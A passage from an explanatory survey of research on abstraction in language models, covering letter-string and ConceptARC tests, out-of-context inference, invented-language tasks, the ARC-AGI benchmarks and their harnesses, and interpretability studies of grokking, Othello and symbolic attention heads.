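Some of the remaining errors may not be failures of abstraction. Suppose a model sees x k l y w become x y l k w and must change h r q a j in the same way. The intended answer is j r q a h, which sorts the letters into the order of the problem's alphabet. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answers. Three of their models scored only 3% to 48% at replacing an out-of-place letter in the two-step problems. In the 2024 preprint, all ten of GPT-4's errors on problems of this type had followed a valid alternative rule.

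The study used a single scrambled alphabet and problems that Webb's team had already published, so the models could have benefited from seeing them in training. Long and colleagues also note that the models used different amounts of computation. Still, it is no longer plausible that language models in general can't apply these rules outside the normal alphabet.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

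The letter-string studies mostly scored answers. ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, has also allowed researchers to examine the rules behind the answers. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. Each group of puzzles is built around one simple concept, such as inside and outside. Mitchell (2023) reported in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that GPT-4 was far behind people on these puzzles.

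In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to produce the final grid and describe the rule in words. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three classes: correct rules that used the intended concept, rules that fitted the examples but relied on a different feature, and wrong rules.

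Suppose the intended rule is to keep the largest shape, but the largest shape in every example is also blue. "Keep the blue shape" then fits every example, and it will give the right grid if the largest shape in the test is blue too. Checking whether the grid is correct can't distinguish the two rules, but reading the written rule can.

When the models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour, the best of them produced about as many correct grids as people did, but their rules relied on unintended features much more often. When the models received the grids as images, they produced far fewer correct grids, though they often found a rule that expressed the intended concept and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract from text and understated their ability to abstract from images.

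The written rule is imperfect evidence, because a model may describe one rule and use another. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human rules came from an earlier study that collected them only for correctly solved tasks, while the models had to give a rule every time. All three models are now more than a year old.

### Facts that no single example contains

With a puzzle, the evidence for the rule is in the prompt. Stating a rule or fact whose evidence is spread across thousands of separate training examples is more surprising. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues reported several such cases in *Connecting the Dots*. In one, they took pretrained models and trained them further on statements about an unnamed city, identified only by a code number. Each statement gave the distance from this city to a known one.

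Suppose an unnamed city is 5,840 kilometres from New York, 3,210 from Cairo and 9,710 from Tokyo. Each distance fits a circle of places, but only the area around Paris fits all three. No training example named the city or listed the distances together. When the researchers asked about the city after training, a model could identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. It did so without any of the distances in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning.

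Other models in the study trained on the results of single coin tosses and could then say whether the coin was biased. Some trained on pairs of numbers, such as 4 and 12 or 7 and 21, and could then define the function linking them and work out the input from the output. Performance was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated structures.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a similar effect with behaviour. They trained models on examples of choosing the riskier of two options, without describing the choices as risky. The models later described themselves as willing to take risks.

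A model might name Paris just because the city is famous, so a fair test must use several hidden cities and check what the model answers before the extra training. A model also learns much more easily from many examples about one hidden fact than from a few hints scattered through trillions of tokens. Even so, the model could not have produced these answers only by recalling its training examples, because no example contained them. So if developers remove a dangerous fact from training data, a model may still be able to reconstruct it from what remains.

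### Rules that go against habit

A different kind of test gives the model the rules and asks for text that its training would make very unlikely. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used invented languages to test the strong claim that language models only reuse surface patterns, such as which words tend to appear together. They described each language in English and gave no sample sentences. The models were GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama (pretrained only), and Qwen with and without written reasoning. Each model made 50 attempts at each task.

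A story task tested whether models just repeat whatever is in the prompt. The first prompt asked for an ordinary English story. The second asked for the same thing but also listed some letter pairs that are rare in English. The third described those pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. In GPT-4o's typical story, the rare pairs made up 0% of all letter pairs with the first prompt, 0.2% with the second and 57% with the third. Qwen and OLMo showed the same pattern. For Llama, the difference between the second and third prompts was too small to be reliable.

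The translation tasks required models to combine many rules, about 15 in total, covering vocabulary, word order and family relationships among other things. Under one rule, the ending -qw marked the past tense, -jx the present and -kz the future in the first language, but in the second language -jx marked the past, -kz the present and -qw the future. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did.

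A harder translation had about 17 requirements, and its answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 means an output contains the same short runs of characters as the answer, Qwen typically scored 0.65 when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen sometimes produced the exact answer. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

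Partial similarity is weak evidence, because a jumble of the right symbols would also score higher than a random string. The exact translations are much stronger evidence, and enough to refute the strong claim, because the models could not have copied them from the prompt and even one misapplied rule would have spoiled the match. But the models received the rules in words, so the study shows that they can apply and combine unfamiliar rules, not that they can discover them. The steep drop on the harder task also shows that familiar symbols still matter a great deal.

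### Verb classes before individual verbs

In grokking, as in one common picture of learning, a network first stores cases and later finds what they share. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found a different order in GPT-2 small. They used 450 snapshots of the model, saved over 400,000 training steps.

They compared groups of verbs that take the same preposition but different nouns. People give, sell or grant things to a recipient, while they go, walk or flee to a place. A model that has learned this will expect "family" more after "gave it to the" and "airport" more after "walked to the". Jian and Manning took about 3,800 real sentences containing 71 such verbs, averaged the model's predictions for each verb, and measured how much any two verbs differed:

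$$D_{JS}(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(A\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(B\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(A+B)$$

A and B are the predictions for the two verbs, M is their average, and D is the extra loss from using M instead of each verb's own predictions. If the predictions are 80% "family" and 20% "airport" for one verb, and the reverse for the other, then M is 50% for each noun and D is 0.28 bits. D is zero if the predictions for both verbs are the same.

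The two classes separated about 50 steps before verbs within a class, such as "give" and "sell", began to differ. If the model learned verb by verb, the order should have been the reverse. In a second comparison, between verbs like "speak with" and verbs like "spray with", both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Verbs in the same class then kept moving apart until the end of training, so the model moved from general distinctions to more specific ones.

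This might reflect the data, if differences between classes are easier to pick up than differences between individual verbs. To check, Jian and Manning built a simple learner that only counted which words appeared with each verb. Given the same kind of text, it distinguished individual verbs first and classes later. The early classes in GPT-2 therefore seem to come from how the network learns, not from the text alone.

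The abstractions were still limited in scope. In "the person that they sold the land to" and "the person that they spoke with", no noun should follow the final preposition, because "the person" already fills that role. GPT-2 began to learn this at about step 950 for verbs like "speak" but only at about step 1,900 for verbs like "sell". It had learned the pattern one class of verbs at a time rather than as a single principle.

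Jian and Manning tested one small model on English verbs. The order of learning was the same in three training runs with different random starting points, but larger models may differ. The study measured only predictions, so it doesn't establish whether the network represents the verb classes explicitly. Still, it shows that abstraction can appear hundreds of steps into an ordinary pretraining run of 400,000, without a long period of memorizing examples first.

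### Tests and controls

This table matches each sign with a suitable test, the most likely way to fake it, and a control.

| Sign | Test | Possible confound | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success when surface details change | Scramble the alphabet | Stored versions of familiar lists; trouble with counting | Make a new alphabet; test counting separately; also change the rule |
| Learning from few examples | Show two solved cases, then a new one | The examples select a rule the model already has | Invent a rule for the test |
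| Combining known rules | Require two or more changes at once | The combination was in the training data | Withhold it; test each rule separately |
| Extending to longer cases | Sort or add longer strings | Length doesn't make the task harder | Choose a rule that takes more work as length grows |
| Stating the rule | Ask for the rule as well as the answer | The model states one rule and uses another | Use cases where rival rules give different answers |
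| Revising the rule | Add an example that contradicts the first guess | Repeated guessing | Fix the number of attempts; check which part changes |
| Inferring a fact from scattered examples | Ask for a fact that no single example contains | A lucky guess at a famous answer | Hide several facts; ask before and after training |

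## What have the ARC puzzles and games shown?

A developer could prepare a model for letter-string puzzles, because they draw on a handful of rules. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, makes such preparation harder by giving every task its own rule. Chollet published it in 2019 as a practical test of his idea that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released harder versions in March 2025 and March 2026. All three versions test how well AI systems can find an unfamiliar rule.

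### A new rule for every grid

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The second grid in each pair is a changed version of the first, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. For example, if the first grids contain green outlines, some closed and some with a gap, and the closed ones are yellow inside in the second grids, the rule is to fill enclosed areas with yellow. The solver must produce the whole answer grid, which can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and gets two attempts.

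*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tasks assume only what nearly all children know by age four, such as what an object is and how to count a few of them. Official scores come from tasks that the foundation keeps private. Two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%.

The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. Contestants did better with test-time training, which trains a network further on the few examples in each new task. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest, ARC Prize (2024) reported.

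The breakthrough for language models came on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI's o3, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the test set as 100 private tasks. o3's training had included the public tasks, which share the test's format, but not the test answers.

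Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, the score rose by only five points, even though developers put far more data and computation into pretraining. In a 2025 comparison from ARC Prize, xAI's Grok 3 scored 5.5% when answering directly, while the much smaller Grok 3 Mini scored 16.5% at its low reasoning setting. In March 2026, the foundation wrote that the newest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without test-time reasoning. These results are some of the best evidence against the strong scaling claim, though a still larger pretrained model might do better. They fit the broad claim well, because reinforcement learning and test-time computation raised the scores.

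However, a good score on these puzzles doesn't require general intelligence. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters that starts from random values for each puzzle and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone. It looks for the shortest description of the examples, the same principle that favours column addition over a table of sums. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set. Another tiny network, with 7 million parameters, reached 45%. Neither could hold a conversation or write a program. So although a very low score shows that a system has trouble finding new rules, a high score is little evidence of what else it can do.

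### Several rules at once

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of the first version but made the rules more complex. For example, the solver might have to count the holes in each shape, look up that number in a small key elsewhere in the grid, and give the shape the colour found there. A typical task takes people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. More than 400 people without special training took part in the calibration, and each task was solved by at least two people.

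A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 contest with a score of 24%, using a model with 4 billion parameters, many computer-generated practice puzzles and test-time training. Commercial models could do better at a higher price. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at 81 cents a task, and the company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 a task, with software that made the model check and revise its answers.

A year later the contest was effectively over. On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private tasks (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, which won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). The winning systems ran offline, so they couldn't query a commercial model or look anything up.

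Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model separately write and test programs that perform the change, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices in design and training, none of which explains it alone. A network with only 76 million parameters and no pretraining scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. These results only partly support the broad scaling claim, because people built the systems specifically for this contest.

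### The colour-code clue

The foundation has found evidence that commercial models had also been trained on ARC material. The puzzle files store each cell as a digit, and a convention outside the files assigns each digit a colour. The foundation tested Gemini 3 by sending only the digits, without mentioning ARC or the colours. The model's reasoning still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct colours, so its training data must have included ARC material.

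The foundation is concerned about a subtler kind of contamination, which doesn't require the model to have seen the private answers. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. The private puzzles would still be new, but the training data would contain many closely similar puzzles for each one. The foundation thinks this happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it.

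Such a model would still have learned rules it could apply to new grids, unlike a stored table. But the skill would not be emergent, because developers had trained for it. It would also count for less under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with turn-based games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. At launch, the official prompt contained only the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and instructions for sending an action. In a game code-named ls20, the player carries a symbol that must match a target. Touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour. Energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. The player has to discover all of this by trying things.

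Every game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and easier than the rest. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and rejected any level that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. They also tested novelty with a form of compression. If one program that could play two games was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too similar.

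A player who needs h actions on a level, where h is the human baseline, gets full marks. The baseline comes from a better-than-average player among the people who finished the level. An AI system that needs a actions gets

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}$$

up to a cap slightly above 100%. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. In practice, official tests stop a system at about five times the human number, when finishing would earn only about 4%. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level provides 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21, so a system that plays the first three levels perfectly and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%.

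The formula counts moves in the game but not the system's thinking time between moves or any practice before the test. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### Why the first models failed

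When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On 1 May, ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, an error analysis based on 160 recorded games. AI coding tools compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%.

The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a picture. Opus identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped or poured paint, but it never combined these into a plan.

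Both models also mistook unfamiliar games for games from their training data. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as a version of Breakout, the game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted moves testing that idea. Its training data hurt its play here because a superficial likeness led it to assume the wrong rules.

Sometimes a model won a level with a false theory of the game. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept using the same theory and never recovered. The theory was a shortcut, like adding without carrying, that worked only in the easiest case.

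ARC Prize described the difference between the models in terms of compression. Opus compressed its observations into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea without settling on it. In a game about reflections, for example, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong. Because GPT-5.5's reasoning is normally hidden, ARC Prize used a different test mode for this part of the analysis than for the official score.

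### What the test made models forget

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test, although OpenAI says the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI blamed the score on the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, describes two ways the harness limited the model's memory. After every action, it discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the visible reply. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold only about forty frames.

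OpenAI changed both settings by using its own harness, which kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarise the record when it grew too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its written output fell to a sixth of what it had been. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

OpenAI had a stake in the result and changed both settings together. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, studied the same problem with a Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four games. The model's scores under the two kinds of harness differed by 63 points. Summarising old turns and inviting the model to take notes closed 86% of the gap. Summarising without the invitation closed 43%, and returning the model's earlier reasoning as well closed the rest. Lencevicius made only one counted run for each game and configuration,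 so these percentages are uncertain.

In a controlled test in the same study, a small OpenAI model saw a fact early in a task and needed it later, after the harness had dropped it. When the model could look the fact up again, it did so and succeeded in all 200 cases. When it couldn't, it succeeded in 15, about as often as it would have by guessing. A small Anthropic model succeeded in all 200 cases when it could look the fact up and in none when it couldn't. Players often can't look up what they have discovered about a game, because the evidence may have appeared only once.

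In March the foundation refused to use harnesses for official scores because it held that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need them. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried these on the others. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. This is a good reason to distrust software designed around particular games, but a weaker reason to object to letting a model keep its own thoughts, which human players do without help.

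By September, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* listed results from two setups, the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only whatever notes the model writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own system for keeping reasoning and summarising long conversations. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, calls the Standard harness provider-neutral and the adapter, in Astra's case, specific to OpenAI. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, but the adapter gives better evidence of whether a model can learn a game.

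### The scores of late 2026

On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that, on games outside the public set, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. OpenAI used the higher figure in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement and said that the model "saturates" the test. Faisal gives the December scores.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
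|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Memory explains much of the difference between the last two columns, but it can't explain the rise within the Standard column. Neither Sol nor Astra had access to its earlier reasoning there, yet Astra scored eight times as high. Even with better memory, Sol reached only 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games. Scores across the year aren't perfectly comparable, because the official prompt later invited notes more explicitly, but that change in wording is unlikely to account for most of a 55-point rise.

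Astra's results at different reasoning settings show that more computation can partly make up for lost memory. With the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% at medium effort and barely changed with more effort. A model that has lost its earlier conclusions presumably has to work them out again at each move, so more thinking helps. With the Standard harness, maximum effort also cost less than medium effort, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.

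These systems combine pretraining, reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so their success is evidence for the broad scaling claim but almost no evidence for or against the strong one. The leaderboard lists models without extended reasoning only for the first two versions. Whether a harness that writes summaries goes beyond "general learning methods" depends partly on how the term is defined, but the harness contains no knowledge of the games, and developers use the same arrangement in ordinary products.

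### Could the models simply not read the grids?

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that the real obstacle was perception. A model that receives a frame as 4,096 numbers has to work out which cells touch and which form a wall. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. With raw numbers, it kept running into walls and failed after 200 to 300 actions. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, 12 with a picture and a description of the layout, and 6 when it could also write code. The human baseline is about 10.

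The effect is large, but Banwait tried each form only once. In a further test, a model failed a harder level from screenshots, then solved it in six actions after receiving a briefing. Banwait takes this as evidence that the model could plan all along. But the briefing explained what the objects did, which is most of what a player has to discover, so it removed the need for abstraction as well as the difficulty of interpreting the screenshots.

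Other evidence suggests that perception is only part of the answer. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a specially built harness, and the foundation concluded that the frame format wasn't holding models back. On the ConceptARC puzzles, models produced more correct grids from text than from images. Banwait's own system, which computes shapes and connections before the model sees them, scored 16.53% in the offline ARC-AGI-3 contest. Frieder's system used the same open model under the same nine-hour limit and reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its agents tested guesses with short bursts of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files.

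### Writing down the rules of a game

ARC Prize observed that Astra's notes described unfamiliar games in compact symbolic form. The model wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. For instance, a note might reduce dozens of frames of ls20 to "marker R: symbol turns 90°; station: one use". Such a note would keep what the frames have in common and drop thousands of irrelevant cells, as an abstraction should. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to produce this kind of abstraction in the spring.

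The rules a model writes down can be a poor guide to what it uses. But Astra's play is also strong evidence that it had a fairly accurate idea of the rules, because it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Random play almost never solves these levels, and a player without such an idea would waste moves. The notes could still be a by-product of some other process inside the network, so the best test is to change how a model records its rules and see whether it plays worse.

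Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Schema*, using a harness that makes a model write its theory of the game as a program that predicts the next frame. The harness runs the program against every move so far and reports any mismatch. The model can then search for a plan inside the program without making real moves, and execution stops as soon as a prediction fails. In ls20, for example, a program predicted that a key would stay orange. The key turned blue, and the model had to add a rule for the marker it had touched.

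On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with Anthropic's ordinary coding software and 99.2% with Schema. To find out why, Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human solutions:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Theory written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3% |
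| No search for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The form of the theory matters, then, and so does using it to make predictions that can fail. In one level about fitting connectors together, the version with a prose theory kept revisiting the same rules and took 1,219 actions, while the version with a program took 279. The foundation doesn't accept results on these public games as a measure of progress, but the versions can still be usefully compared because each played the same games with the same model.

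Astra scored as high as Schema did, and on harder games, with a harness that didn't require it to write programs or check them. This suggests that scaled learning may not need a method designed by people, though Schema's success with such a method might suggest that it does. Astra's result resembles the pattern Sutton described in *The Bitter Lesson*, but the comparison is loose because Astra is a newer model and nobody has published what it was trained on.

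### How much practice came first?

For ARC-AGI-3, nobody has reported a clue like the colour codes, but training on similar games remains the hardest explanation to rule out. The 25 public games have been available since March, and a developer could generate thousands more. The designers gave the private games mostly different mechanics, which limits the benefit of such training. But a model that has practised on many invented games may have learned a general routine for exploring them, much as DeepMind's Adaptive Agent did in its simulated world.

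That routine would be a real and useful abstraction about how to learn games, but weaker evidence that the same model could learn an unfamiliar job or science as efficiently. The December ARC-AGI-3 competition has a similar limit, because Tufa Labs won it with 72.56% using an offline system that people had prepared for this kind of game. A cleaner test would compare versions of one model trained with and without generated games, but no developer has published such a comparison.

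### The designers' judgements at the start of the year

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that reaching high accuracy on the first two versions was now mainly an engineering problem, and December's scores support this. Their claim that doing so efficiently still required "fundamental science and new ideas" looks wrong, at least for the amount of computing needed. Frieder's system ran for twelve hours on four graphics processors and combined many improvements, none of them decisive. Efficiency in Chollet's fuller sense, which includes all the practice before the test, remains unmeasured.

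They placed machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation to produce paradigm-shifting innovation" firmly in "the realm of science fiction". In its March report the foundation still considered them well out of reach. Within six months Astra was adapting to new games in fewer moves than most people. Later results have also undercut the claim about innovation. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team itself pointed in December to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and to an OpenAI proof about the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The team thinks such work uses the same abilities as its games, including planning, memory and choosing goals.

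A system can solve a famous problem without inventing a new way of thinking about it. The foundation plans to examine this difference with ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027. The test will require players to create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

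## What does abstraction look like inside a network?

Passing all of these tests doesn't show how a system got its answers. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC games, for instance, might describe rules that the network doesn't use. To find out, researchers examine a network's activity, meaning the numbers its units pass on as it processes an input, and sometimes change those numbers partway through.

### Decoding, invariance and intervention

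Suppose a network has learned to add three-digit numbers, and we want to know whether it carries. The units column produces a carry in 478 + 356 but not in 421 + 356. We can record the network's activity on thousands of sums and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activity alone whether there was a carry. If the probe works on new sums, the activity contains information about carrying.

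If a probe can recover a sum from a network's activity, that is weak evidence that the network computed it, because the activity may hold little more than copies of the digits, and a powerful enough probe could do the addition itself. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, and they check how well the same probe does on an untrained network. Even a good result shows only a correlation, since the network may never use the information.

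Invariance across examples is better evidence of abstraction. If the network has an abstraction for carrying, the same pattern of activity should mark the carry in both 8 + 6 and 9 + 3, and a probe trained to detect carries in some pairs of digits should detect them in others. A network that stored a separate fact for every pair would not need a shared pattern.

The strongest evidence comes from a causal intervention. If we add the carry pattern to the network's activity while it computes 421 + 356, its answer should change from 777 to 787. Random damage would also change the answer, but it would rarely add exactly ten.

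### Grokking and clock arithmetic

One of the most complete accounts of a learned abstraction comes from a network that adds numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine is two. On this one, the numbers start again at 0 after 112. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported grokking in small networks trained on tasks like this (*Grokking*, 2022).

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

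The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. If we spread the 113 numbers evenly around a circle, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. The two angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 117.9, the position of 37. That is the right answer, because 100 + 50 is 113 + 37. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

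$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is highest when c equals the sum:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

Each k stands for a circle on which one step covers k times the basic angle. The network needs several circles because a single one barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by eight scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores 1.4.

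To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance. Removing everything else lowered its loss by 70%, so the remainder had been making its predictions worse.

They also measured how much the network relied on those frequencies throughout training. It memorised the examples in the first 1,400 passes and gradually built the circular method over the next 8,000, while its score on new sums stayed low. The score jumped only when the network shed its memorised answers, so an ability that had developed gradually seemed to emerge suddenly. The network shed those answers because of weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks every parameter, and the circular method works with smaller parameters than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never grokked.

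Later researchers found that other training settings produced a different method, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. This cast doubt on whether networks converge on a common solution. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one procedure, in which each group of units narrows the answer to a set of spaced-out candidates and only the right answer is in every set. Similarly, the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10.

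*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network trained to multiply on a clock turns multiplication into addition. On a seven-hour clock, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their positions in that list, 2 and 3, and read off the fifth entry, 5. The network does something similar with 113 hours. Earlier work had suggested a messier method that uses every frequency instead of a few, because the analysts had looked for the wrong kind of wave. Researchers can therefore fail to find structure in a network because they used the wrong tool.

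### The Othello board

Games are a harder case than clock arithmetic, which has a short formula, because a network has to keep track of a board that isn't in its input. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small transformer trained on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, written as lists of moves such as E3 and F4. In Othello, a player traps the opponent's discs between two of their own and flips them, so a square can change colour many times. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, yet the network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because another network did almost as well when its training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

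Li and colleagues then trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. More powerful, nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The researchers got more convincing evidence by changing the activity so that the probe read one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. Judged against that board, they contained an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for positions that no legal game could reach.

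Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The probes had been trained to classify discs as black or white, but the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, and adding a single pattern to the network's activity was enough to change which player it represented as owning a disc. The network doesn't always use the full board to find legal moves, though. Late in the game, it often computes the moves before it has finished computing the board, presumably by a simpler method that is good enough when few squares are empty.

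In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows only that someone could work out a model of the world from a capable agent's choices. Researchers studying Othello found such a model inside the network and showed that the network uses it. However, these networks were trained only on Othello, and a large language model has to represent far more than a board of 64 squares.

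### From words to variables and back

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looked for an abstraction in a full-sized language model, Meta's Llama3-70B. The model saw two three-word groups made from random words and had to finish a third group. Under the ABA rule, the third word repeats the first, so after "cup moon cup" and "tree fish tree", "lamp road" should continue with "lamp". Under the ABB rule, the third word repeats the second, so after "cup moon moon" and "tree fish fish", the answer is "road". Because the words are arbitrary, knowing which words tend to occur together doesn't help. The model got 95% of these problems right.

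Transformers move information between words through attention heads. Each head compares the current word with earlier ones and copies information from those that match best. Yang and colleagues found that three kinds of head work in sequence to solve the problem.

In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn words into variables. In "cup moon cup", the heads at the second "cup" attend to the first and copy mainly its position in the group rather than the word itself. This marks the second "cup" as an A. In "cup moon moon", the last word matches the middle one, so it is marked as a B.

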